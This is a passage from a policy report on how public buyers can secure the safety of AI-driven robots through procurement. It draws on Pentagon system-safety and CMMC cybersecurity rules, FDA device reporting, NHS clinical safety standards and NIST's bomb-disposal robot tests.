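| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

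Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, an official must then accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. A programme manager can accept a medium or low risk, but a serious risk requires acceptance by the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk requires acceptance by the service's top acquisition official. The future users must also formally agree to any serious or high risk.

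Suppose an army depot orders 50 driverless carts that weigh 400 kg and carry spare parts along aisles where people walk. One hazard is that a cart comes round a blind corner and crushes a worker against a rack. This could kill, so the severity is catastrophic. The engineers estimate the chance at 1 in 500 over a cart's life, which counts as occasional. A catastrophic hazard with an occasional probability is high risk in the table.

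The standard ranks remedies in the order they should be considered. The first is to remove the hazard by design, for example with separate routes for carts and people, but this depot has no room for them. The others, in order, are design changes that reduce the risk, safety devices, warnings, and finally training and protective clothing. The supplier fits a laser scanner that cuts the motor when someone is close, on a circuit that the cart's AI controller cannot override. The estimated probability drops to 1 in 20,000, which counts as remote, and the risk falls to serious. If the supplier also limits the cart's speed near people and the force of its motor, so that the worst credible accident is an injury with a few days off work, the risk falls to medium and the programme manager can sign.

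The sign-off is probably more useful than the arithmetic. Probabilities in the "remote" row can differ by a factor of a thousand, so for a fleet of 5,000 carts the same cell could mean nearly five deaths or a 1 in 200 chance of one. The estimates are also hard to test. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials, the depot would need about 3,000 cart lifetimes without such an accident to show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000. In practice the figure comes from engineering judgement, and a named official has to decide whether to believe it.

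For software, the standard sets the amount of analysis and testing by how much control the software has and how bad the outcome could be, rather than by probability alone. If software can cause a death with nothing to stop it, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If it skips any of this, it must either pay for the missing work or treat the risk as high and seek acceptance at that level. Analysing the code of a learned controller reveals little, so the way to move it to a less demanding category is to guard against each hazard with redundant, independent mechanisms, as the scanner does in the depot. A civilian buyer could copy that rule, and it would work even if nobody understood the controller.

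Citing MIL-STD-882 in a contract is not enough to get all this. If the contract names no specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the supplier, and the buyer has to choose and pay for the detailed analyses. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) adds that the standard gives little detail on which remedies suit which level of risk, and borrows remedies from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety systems.

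After a serious accident, the programme office must give investigators its analysis of the contributing hazards and recommend changes to the equipment. It also keeps its hazard log for as long as the system is in use. Tables of severity against probability are now common far outside defence, though it is hard to say how much of that is due to MIL-STD-882. The practice of having the buyer sign off on the remaining risk has spread much less. In civilian machine safety, the manufacturer usually both assesses the risk and decides whether what remains is tolerable.

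### Cybersecurity on the supplier's word

Defence suppliers store drawings, test results and maintenance data that are sensitive but not classified, which officials call controlled unclassified information. DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, protects this data. It requires contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the government's standards institute, and to pass the duty on to subcontractors who handle the data. Contractors must also report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering them. The GSA's AI clause of 2026 has the same deadline.

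The Pentagon has required contractors to apply the 110 requirements since 2016, but for several years it mostly relied on their own assurances that they did. In 2019 its Inspector General reported that contractors applied the requirements inconsistently, according to GAO, and Congress then ordered a framework for the whole sector. From late 2020 contractors also had to file a self-assessed score before they could win a contract. The maximum score is 110, and each missing requirement deducts up to five points, so a firm that meets none of them scores −203.

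Self-scoring can be less rigorous than an outside audit. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit that accredits the assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements. In its August 2026 letter to the Pentagon, *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB*, it admits that its self-assessments lacked the rigour of the practice audit and the government audit that followed. It attributes this to a conflict of interest, because the IT staff who do the scoring know that their managers may blame them for any gap. The Cyber AB exists to support third-party checks, so the admission helps its case, but the explanation is convincing and would apply equally to a robot maker's own safety engineers.

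A supplier that misstates its compliance risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government. In June 2026 LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had failed to apply the requirements for almost four years. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a seller of compliance software, reports that government auditors had given the company a score of −170.

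Government auditors first have to find such a firm, and there are far too few auditors to visit every supplier. The US Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates the cost for a small firm that assesses itself at about $388,600. A firm weighing that cost against the risk of a settlement like LOGZONE's would expect to save money by ignoring the rules, unless it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 77%. This rough comparison leaves out legal fees and lost contracts, but it suggests why the threat of a lawsuit did not make self-scores reliable.

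### CMMC and the shortage of assessors

The Pentagon responded by establishing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, which it later simplified after complaints about its complexity and cost. CMMC was mainly meant to check whether firms met existing security requirements, and it added few new ones. At Level 1, for basic contract information, firms assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and firms with defence-related data need an audit by an accredited private assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 more requirements and a government audit. The Pentagon planned to phase this in over three years.

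| Phase | Planned start | New in contracts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment, Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Third-party certification, Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government audit, Level 3 | Suspended |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | All levels in all relevant contracts | Suspended |

On 13 July 2026, four months before the second phase, the Pentagon suspended it. The Department of War (the Defense Department's second name) announced the suspension and a 60-day task force review in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). It kept the self-assessments, the 110 requirements, clause 7012 and some government-led audits. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), officials had to remove the third-party and government audit requirements from existing contracts as well as new tenders.

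The shortage of assessors was a large part of the reason. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 companies would have needed an audit and about 100 firms could provide one. Certificates last three years, so each assessor would have had to complete more than 300 audits a year. The actual pace was far slower. Secureframe reported 1,074 certified firms in March 2026, and The Cyber AB reported about 2,000 by mid-August, so the 110 or so assessors were completing around 200 audits a month between them. At that rate, the first round would take about 40 years.

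The Cyber AB partly answers the concern about a shortage of assessors. It says the requirement could start to appear in new tenders only from November, and no firm needed a certificate until it bid for such a contract. It expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. But the shortage was foreseeable. In March 2026 GAO had found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors, and had warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

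Small suppliers, who make up about three-quarters of the sector, objected mainly to the cost. The Pentagon estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The SBA put the cost of third-party certification at about $593,800 per small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The gap suggests that the SBA included much of the cost of meeting the requirements, which had applied to these firms since 2016. If so, the outside check adds about $205,000 to the $388,600 that a self-assessing firm already pays, or roughly a third of the SBA's figure.

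The overall cost is less clear. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses, but multiplying the SBA's per-firm figure by 100,000 firms gives $59 billion. The smaller total must cover fewer firms, fewer costs or a shorter period.

SBA (2026) welcomed the suspension and said small contractors had been warning about the burden for months. Small contractors also complained that government offices often label sensitive data inconsistently, so the main contractors demand full compliance from every subcontractor, including some that will never handle the data. This complaint would apply to almost any flow-down duty.

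The Cyber AB replies that about 80% of the assessor firms are small businesses themselves and have met the same requirements. But those firms work in computer security, so their success is weaker evidence that a machine shop with thirty employees could meet them too.

*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's review drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which favoured the pause. The assessors asked how anyone would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, conceded that this was unresolved. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

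### When a supplier's word is not enough

Going back to self-assessment did not restore confidence in it. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' self-assessed scores were at a record high in August 2026, but that many of the same contractors doubted their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the same pattern in two industry surveys. The companies behind those surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products, so they gain from such doubts. LOGZONE's −170 is better evidence, but it comes from only one firm, which the auditors may have had reason to suspect.

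Some large contractors had begun to demand proof on their own. L3Harris Missile Solutions asked its suppliers for certificates by 30 July 2026, and the Pentagon's order did not require it to drop the demand. Elbit Systems of America told suppliers to keep working on their security during the pause. Most firms in a survey by Redspin, which sells assessments, were still pursuing certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Similarly, the main contractors in the aerospace industry filled the gap after 1995. A public buyer that announces a check and then withdraws it may still get much of the effect, but with less uniform terms.

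In June 2026 the government proposed a rule that would extend two defence requirements, protecting data and reporting incidents within 72 hours, to nearly every federal contractor. Contractors would attest to their own compliance, with no outside check.

Private customers gain much less, because a supplier can put the government's data in a separate, protected part of its network and leave the rest unchanged. The Cyber AB did this with a dedicated area in Microsoft's government cloud.

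CMMC protects the buyer's data on the supplier's computers but does not cover the security of the product. A robot maker could hold a Level 2 certificate and still send updates to its robots through a server that an attacker can take over. Davies made the related criticism that CMMC contained nothing on protecting a production line from attack. A buyer of robots would have to write separate terms for the update system and the robot's remote controls.

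A robot certificate would at least face a smaller queue. Prather and Keller count a little over 120 humanoid developers, against more than 100,000 defence suppliers, so a few laboratories could test them all. Deciding what to test would be harder. CMMC took more than five years to get from launch to its first phase, even though its assessors had a settled list of 110 requirements. A buyer could require outside testing only for hazards that already have a test, such as stopping distance, and accept the supplier's word on the rest until laboratories can test for them. A proposed ban on military purchases of Chinese humanoids would be simpler to check, since an official can establish a robot's country of origin more easily than its safety, but a robot's origin is weak evidence of whether it is safe.

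Updates are harder to handle. Davies described a compliance audit as a check at a single point in time and wants continuous monitoring instead. Under CMMC, a firm must affirm every year that it still complies, and a significant change to its network can require a new assessment. The Cyber AB reports that keeping up with such changes has been one of its main difficulties since it passed its own audit. A robot's controller may change far more often than an office network, so a purchasing contract would have to define which updates count as significant and who pays for the new test.

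## Hospitals and health services buying medical devices

The Pentagon had to write its own rules for its suppliers' computer networks and find people to check compliance. A hospital buying an infusion pump has less to do, because a regulator has already decided whether the manufacturer may sell it. Hospitals could therefore concentrate on what the regulator left out, which for about twenty years was mostly cybersecurity.

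### What US law secures before a hospital buys

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, sorts them by risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices need only clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

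The da Vinci surgical robot took the second route in 2000. A surgeon at a console steers its instruments inside the patient, so it is not AI-driven, but it has one of the longest public safety records of any robot that touches people. A hospital buying one decides which surgeons may use it and how much training they need, since the FDA leaves those decisions to hospitals, but it doesn't have to specify how the arms must move or run thousands of trials.

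The FDA also has a way to decide which updates need a new check. A manufacturer must file again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead ask the FDA to authorize a plan for future changes in advance, an option meant mainly for AI-based devices. The plan lists the expected changes, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. Changes within the plan need no new filing. A robot buyer could write the same kind of plan into a contract if it had engineers able to judge it.

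The federal regulation 21 CFR 803 covers accident reports for medical devices. Manufacturers have had to report since December 1984, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*, and a 1990 law extended the duty to hospitals and similar facilities. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives the current deadlines.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
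| Manufacturer | Event that needs urgent action to protect the public | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Malfunction without death or serious injury | Voluntary | None |

According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer has 30 days to report an event, starting when it learns of the event from any source. The duty to report malfunctions is especially useful because it covers near misses, which American workplace law doesn't.

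### The public record and its gaps

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It receives more than two million a year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for all the products it regulates. The new system was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May, but the old search page was still online in late July.

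*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016) is an analysis by outside researchers of 10,624 reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In some cases, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient or electricity arced from the instrument. There were about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 operations, and the rate stayed fairly steady as more hospitals bought robots. A report doesn't prove that the robot caused the harm, but any hospital could read these results before buying.

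The researchers needed the number of operations to calculate the rate, but FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* (MAUDE) database doesn't contain it. FDA warns that the reports alone cannot show how common an event is.

Many reports also arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) said that manufacturers had failed to submit over 1.2 million reports within the legal deadline, but that total seems to include reports without usable dates. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022, 71% were on time, 13.6% were late and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. About 600,000 were therefore definitely late, and more than 400,000 arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

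Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few firms, but it has sometimes been lenient. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study which found that the FDA had accepted incomplete, inaccurate and delayed information from some companies. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result. Until 2019 the FDA also let some manufacturers file summary reports that never appeared in MAUDE.

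Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, so the record depends mainly on the companies with the most to lose from it. Hospitals see the failures first but are not required to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

### Cybersecurity, where buyers moved first

For years the FDA addressed device security mainly through nonbinding guidance. Hospitals had a more immediate interest, because an attacker could use one outdated device to get into the whole network. They began asking manufacturers for security information long before Congress acted.

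The Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security (MDS2), which dates from 2004, is a standard questionnaire that manufacturers complete for each product and give to hospitals on request. The 2019 edition has more than 200 questions, such as whether the device stores patient data, who can install security patches and whether the manufacturer can connect remotely. Manufacturers attest to their own answers. Copying a completed form costs them almost nothing, so private hospitals can get the same information as public ones. In the spillover model, MDS2 is a term with a fixed cost *F* and almost no cost per unit.

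Large buyers went further. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs about 170 hospitals for former members of the armed forces, reviews a device's MDS2 and a second security questionnaire before purchase. It also keeps medical devices on isolated parts of its network, a precaution that works even if the manufacturer's answers are wrong. The Mayo Clinic, a private nonprofit hospital group, invited outside hackers to attack its devices in 2013. They found serious weaknesses, and Mayo began to require security testing before it signed purchase contracts, a step few other hospitals could afford.

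The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry-led advisory body, published the first version of a model contract in March 2022, which offered smaller hospitals a way to get similar terms. Mayo, the device maker Siemens Healthineers and Premier, which negotiates purchases for many hospitals, led the two years of drafting, according to the council's *Health Industry Publishes Model Contract Language for Medical Technology Cybersecurity* (2022).

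The current version, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Model Contract-Language for MedTech Cybersecurity* (2025), has 48 clauses. They require the supplier to tell the hospital within three business days of discovering that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. The supplier has 30 days to report other flaws whose risk is not under control, and five days to report a confirmed breach of the hospital's data. It must also give three years' notice before ending support.

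Two of the clauses matter especially for robots. The first requires features that protect a device's intended use even after an attacker has compromised the device. For a robot, that could mean stopping safely regardless of what the hijacked software commands. The second requires the supplier to warn customers if an update may change their security and privacy settings. It doesn't cover changes in how a machine behaves, so a robot buyer would have to add a requirement to warn about those.

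Manufacturers helped write the contract text, and it allows exceptions. If a product can't yet meet the terms on malware protection, encryption or passwords, the supplier can often provide a plan to comply within two years or justify not complying. The exceptions probably made the contract easier to sign, but a hospital that wants a firm requirement has to delete them.

### The law that followed

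Congress passed section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, nine months after the first model contract. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. To sell a new one, the manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security holes after sale, and a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device. The manufacturer must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide regular patches, with urgent ones outside the schedule. Since 2023, the FDA has been able to turn away applications that lack the required information.

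The model contract probably didn't cause the law. The FDA had already said in 2018 that it might ask Congress for powers to require patches and component lists. The law seems to have influenced the contract's detailed clause on component lists, since the council added it only in the second version. The clause is still useful because section 524B requires manufacturers to send the list to the FDA, while a hospital needs it to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects its machines.

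Contracts also remain important for older equipment, because Section 524B applies when a manufacturer files for a new device or a significant change, and hospitals can keep a scanner or a pump for ten years or more. But the law covers the product itself, unlike the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification.

There is little evidence on how many hospitals used the terms. The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports about 1,500 downloads of the first version and 98 comments from users. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and some of the downloads must have gone to manufacturers and consultants. The American Hospital Association supports putting cybersecurity requirements in contracts (AHA, 2025), but its support is little evidence of what hospitals sign. The download and comment figures also do not show whether devices became more secure. If security did improve after 2023, it would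 be hard to separate the effect of the contracts from that of the law.

### England's safety standards for health software

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two safety standards for health IT systems, first introduced in 2009, which cover buyers as well as sellers. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a system and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, and keep a hazard log.

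According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the hazard log records each hazard's discovery and risk rating, the measures taken against it, and later monitoring. A report then presents the safety case, which is the argument that the system is safe. The manufacturer writes one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital must also write its own, because a program that is safe on one ward may cause errors on another that works differently.

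Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), measured compliance by sending freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of these, 178 supplied data on 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among deployments whose status the organisations could give, 17.3% had both safety cases, about 13% had one and 70.1% had none. Only 13 organisations had complete records, and the largest of these used 50 products.

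Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services. A missing document doesn't prove that a product is dangerous, and some of the software predates the standards. But faults in such software can stay hidden for years. The researchers cite a coding error in a widely used calculator of heart-disease risk, which affected at least 260,000 people and went on for seven years before anyone acted on it.

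NHS bodies are not supposed to buy a product without the manufacturer's safety case, but about three-quarters of deployments had no record of one. One organisation wrote that it didn't ask for the document when buying because suppliers should provide it by default.

Staffing explains part of this. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) summarises a follow-up that found the equivalent of about 1.3 full-time safety officers per NHS trust (trusts run hospitals). Trusts reported an average of 107 products, or about 80 per full-time officer. If each review took a week, an officer would need nearly two years to review all 80 once, with no time for updates.

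NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations need only "have regard to" the current standards, which date from 2018, although the compliance study calls them legal requirements. Parliament has since created a duty to comply and allowed it to cover IT suppliers, but these powers are likely to take effect only through revised standards. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

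NHS buyers also use a checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC). It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. According to NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, the manufacturer keeps a completed form for each version of its product, and the buyer's own specialists assess it. A new form with 25% fewer questions came out in February 2026 and replaced the old one on 6 April. Buyers may add requirements but should not write their own version of the form.

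NHS England doesn't endorse any outside certifier for DTAC, although it is considering a certification scheme and a central store for completed forms. DTAC excludes hardware and the software embedded in it, so it would not cover a robot's onboard controller. DCB0129 can cover hardware, but only as part of a health IT system.

### What robot buyers can copy

Some hospital robots already come under medical device law. In the United States, a machine that lifts patients out of bed is a medical device, but one that carries linen to the ward generally isn't, even though either could knock a patient over. The lifting robot is subject to FDA rules and mandatory accident reporting, while the hospital has to secure the linen robot's safety by contract. The distinction also affects trade, because the US listing of foreign-made robots exempts medical devices.

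The way hospitals pool their buying would work well for robots. Nearly all American hospitals use group purchasing organisations such as Premier, which negotiate contracts that many members can use. These groups routinely agree on common contract terms like those small agencies need to attract bidders, and their engineers can review a robot once for all members. The NHS has common rules, but each trust assesses products largely on its own, with about one officer for the work.

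Purchasing groups have a financial reason not to enforce safety strictly. Their income comes mainly from fees that suppliers pay as a percentage of sales, so a group loses money if it drops a popular product. Public buyers could avoid this by funding the group themselves. They would still need to check safety at each site, as DCB0160 requires, because a robot that is safe in a wide warehouse aisle may not be safe on a crowded ward.

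A standard disclosure form is the easiest of these tools to copy. A robot version of MDS2 could cover what the machine does when it loses power or someone presses the emergency stop, which modes the manufacturer has tested, who can steer it remotely and what its sensors record. The manufacturer should complete it for every software version, as with DTAC. Public buyers could agree on the questions long before laboratories are ready to certify balancing robots, and private customers could use the same answers.

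The form would still rely on the manufacturer's own answers. The hospital model contract partly addresses this by having the supplier warrant that its answers to security questionnaires are complete and accurate, so a false answer is a breach of contract. This helps only if the buyer keeps the form and somebody reads it, and the NHS figures suggest that many buyers would do neither.

The incident database is the part of the FDA system that public buyers can't reproduce through contracts. A contract binds only the parties to it, so even a large group of public buyers would have no right to learn about accidents in private warehouses. The FDA gets reports on devices in both public and private hospitals because the law requires every manufacturer to file them.

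Legislators who use MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device reports, as a model for a robot database should change its design. If a hospital and a manufacturer both report the same event, MAUDE holds two records of it, so the number of reports is not the number of accidents. Its downloadable device data have fields for model, catalogue and lot numbers but no separate field for the software version. A robot database would need that field and a record of how many hours the fleet has run on each version.

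## Bomb-disposal and rescue robots bought against standard tests

Police bomb squads and rescue teams had no regulator to vet their robots before purchase, as hospitals do for most devices, so a government laboratory developed tests that let them measure the robots' performance. This is the closest precedent for buying AI-driven robots, because the products are mobile robots and nearly all the buyers are public bodies.

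Tom Haus, a Los Angeles firefighter, saw robots fail to cross the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. Responders also had few ways to check manufacturers' promises. In 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to develop tests.

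NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* explains how the programme worked. Responders listed their requirements, more than 100 of them from search-and-rescue teams alone. NIST built prototype tests for the most important ones, tried them out at robot competitions and training sites, and took those that worked to ASTM International, a standards body. Robot makers, emergency responders and test administrators have equal representation on the ASTM panel, which is part of the homeland security committee, E54. The panel had adopted 15 tests by about 2014. *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program* (Saidi, 2026) reports more than 20 published standards by June 2026.

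Each standard defines an apparatus, a procedure and a way of scoring, and leaves the pass mark to the buyer. NIST leaves it open because buyers who write a wish list often ask for things that conflict, then end up disappointed or overcharged. It advises them to look up what tested robots have achieved and choose from those results. The GSA's car standards, by contrast, set limits, such as 2,500 pounds of force on the steering wheel test.

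### What the robots have to do

For rough ground, NIST uses a stepfield, a floor of square blocks of different heights that imitates rubble. The blocks are 10 cm wide. *Robust control for multi-legged elongate robots in noisy environments* (2025) describes testing a many-legged robot on a stepfield with blocks up to 12 cm high. In the NIST test, the robot drives at least 150 metres in a figure of eight, and the administrator records its average speed. Other versions of the test add sand, gravel or ramps to the same path. The buyer chooses a lane width of 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 metres to match the mission, such as 0.6 metres for a robot that has to search aircraft.

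The staircase can be as steep as 45 degrees, with wet steel treads. A safety rope catches the robot if it slips. The robot repeats the climb up to 30 times, and the administrator counts the successes and notes the time. On NIST's sample form for this test, a robot loses a track on the 7th climb, rolls over on the 13th and loses a camera on the 28th, but still passes with three failures in 30 climbs.

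The manipulation tests use props that represent bombs. Jacoff, Virts and Saidi, who work on the programme at NIST, describe a test with small visual targets at the bottom of pipes 10 cm long, which the operator can read only by lining up the robot's arm camera with the pipe. In another test, the robot picks up a weight on a 15-degree slope, turns, carries it and puts it down elsewhere. The score is the number of tasks completed and the time they took.

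Radio tests measure how far away the operator can be, with and without a clear line of sight. In one exercise, the operator had to inspect the undersides of nine parked trailers from 10 metres, 75 metres, or 100 metres with the view blocked, depending on the radio's range.

The manufacturer supplies an expert operator, who works out of sight and hearing of the robot and relies only on its cameras and sensors. If the robot gets stuck, the operator may spend up to ten minutes fixing it with materials such as tape and cable ties, but no spare parts. NIST encourages automatic functions. It scores robots that have them in the same way as other robots, and also records how much of the time the operator had to intervene.

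### What 30 attempts can show

A robot passes a test if it has no failures in its first 10 attempts, no more than one in 20, or no more than three in 30. NIST describes this as showing 80% reliability with 80% confidence. NIST also says in *Ground Robot Tests* that whoever pays for the testing can change these thresholds.

If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the binomial formula gives the chance that a robot passes. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has about a 12% chance of failing no more than three times in 30 attempts. Its chance of passing rises to about 20% if the administrator stops as soon as the robot meets the rule for 10 or 20 attempts. That matches the 80% confidence, because such a robot fails the test about four times out of five.

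| True success rate | Chance of passing after all 30 attempts | Chance of passing if testing can stop early |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 4% |
| 80% | 12% | 20% |
| 90% | 65% | 70% |
| 95% | 94% | 95% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A manufacturer may repeat the test as often as it likes, which weakens the test, though every trial after the first must run to 30 attempts. A robot with an 80% success rate has a 38% chance of passing at least one of three trials. The form records the trial number, so a buyer can ask how many trials the robot needed to pass.

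Thirty attempts are also too few to rank two similar robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on AI models, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each system. Studies of robot manipulation usually run 10 to 60, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot controllers.

The tests can show a bomb squad whether a robot will probably get up the stairs, but not whether it will seriously hurt someone once in a thousand uses. A robot that fails once in a hundred attempts passes practically every time, as does one that fails once in a thousand. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At 30 attempts an hour, that is 100 hours for one test and a working year for 20 tests. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one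 failure a day on average in a city with 50 robots that each climbed stairs 20 times a day.

Even 3,000 attempts may not be enough, since *Physical AI* warns that trials can be correlated if they share an operator or a setup. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) concludes that physical testing alone may not support claims about very rare failures, and recommends adding engineering analysis. Such analysis is practical for a simple safeguard like the laser scanner on the army depot's carts.

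NIST calls for a full retest after any change to a robot's configuration, but its examples are all hardware, such as batteries, radios, sensors and arms. Leaving out software updates made sense when a person steered the robot. A full set of 20 to 30 tests takes up to a week, so a robot retested after monthly updates would spend up to a quarter of its time being tested. A quick recheck would often miss a serious decline in reliability. If an update raised a robot's failure rate on stairs from 1% to 10%, the robot would still pass a 30-attempt test about 65% of the time.

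### Who bought robots this way

In 2007 a group of bomb squads around Washington, D.C. held a competition based on early versions of the tests and used the data for a joint $1 million purchase. The squads picked one large robot and one small one so that neighbouring teams could train on the same models, according to *Using Standardized Test Methods to Develop Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a Mobility Engineering Technology article by an engineer at Southwest Research Institute, which runs one of the test sites. The same 13 squads also chose 29 tests to specify robots for dealing with suspicious packages on buses and trains.

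The Pentagon's office for countering improvised bombs made a much larger purchase. It wanted robots light enough for a soldier to throw, so it chose 27 tests and held a competition with NIST in July 2011. It initially bought about $32 million worth of robots for field testing in Afghanistan.

NIST has said that buyers used its tests to specify more than $60 million worth of ground robots. Saidi's more recent figure is over $300 million, but it covers purchasing decisions that NIST helped to inform, which is a looser claim, and it may include drones. Both figures come from NIST, which has an interest in showing that agencies use its work.

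Some of these buyers used a pricing method worth copying. They named a sum, such as $100,000, and asked each manufacturer what it would supply for that amount. Bidders then compete on what the robot can do, whereas under ordinary award scoring a cheap robot can beat a safer one, as in the transit authority example.

In NIST's acceptance test, the manufacturer's operator repeats the original tests with the delivered robot, which should reach at least 80% of the earlier scores. The guide's purchasing steps include no duty to report failures during missions, so a buyer who wants those reports would need to require them in the contract.

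According to NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, the sponsor of a test event sees every robot's name on the comparison charts, while each manufacturer sees only the names of its own robots. A manufacturer can withhold a bad result, which leaves that robot's bar off the chart. NIST advises buyers to treat a missing result as a failure if the test matters for the mission. This arrangement makes it less risky for a firm to take part. The fixed cost *F* in the spillover model is also low, at about a week of one operator's time plus whatever redesign the firm decides to do.

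### Redesigned robots and foreign test sites

Manufacturers changed their products. For the 2011 purchase, NIST devised a test in which someone throws the robot over a 2.4-metre wall. After each throw, the robot must drive along a circle on the ground, and the operator must read warning labels on a barrel and listen to numbers played inside it. Some firms changed their robots' wheels, sprockets or materials so that they would survive ten or more throws, and one added software to keep its robot oriented in the air. NIST reports that the robots finally delivered were clearly more capable and reliable than those it first tested. NIST had no comparison group and was judging its own programme, but the design changes are specific enough to be believable.

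The effect extended beyond American firms. Andreas Ciossek of the German manufacturer Telerob told Mobility Engineering Technology that he improved his robot's controls by watching other people run it through the tests. He also used the results in sales, because customers trusted data that the company hadn't produced itself.

The tests spread to other countries partly because they are cheap to build. The programme's leader told Federal News Network that people make the apparatus from wood, PVC pipes and buckets. A Japanese institute in Kobe opened a test site in 2011, and the German armed forces opened one in Koblenz in 2012. Jacoff and colleagues later counted more than 10 facilities around the world with the entire set. NATO's bomb-disposal teams have adopted some of the methods, according to Service to America Medals. There is less evidence on how many foreign governments made the tests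 a condition of purchase.

Private customers never bought many bomb-disposal robots, so this case is weak evidence about whether government purchasing rules affect private buyers. The tests are also used for training. More than 250 bomb technicians have trained with the ground-robot tests, and organizations for police and fire services have used NIST's drone tests to certify thousands of pilots.

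### Ability is not the same as safety

The tests mostly measure what a robot can do. NIST's June 2011 list of ground tests had only three under "safety", all still prototypes. They covered what the robot does when it loses its radio link, what it does when it loses power, and how far someone can throw or drop it. None measured how quickly the robot stops when a person steps in front of it, or how hard it presses against someone it has trapped.

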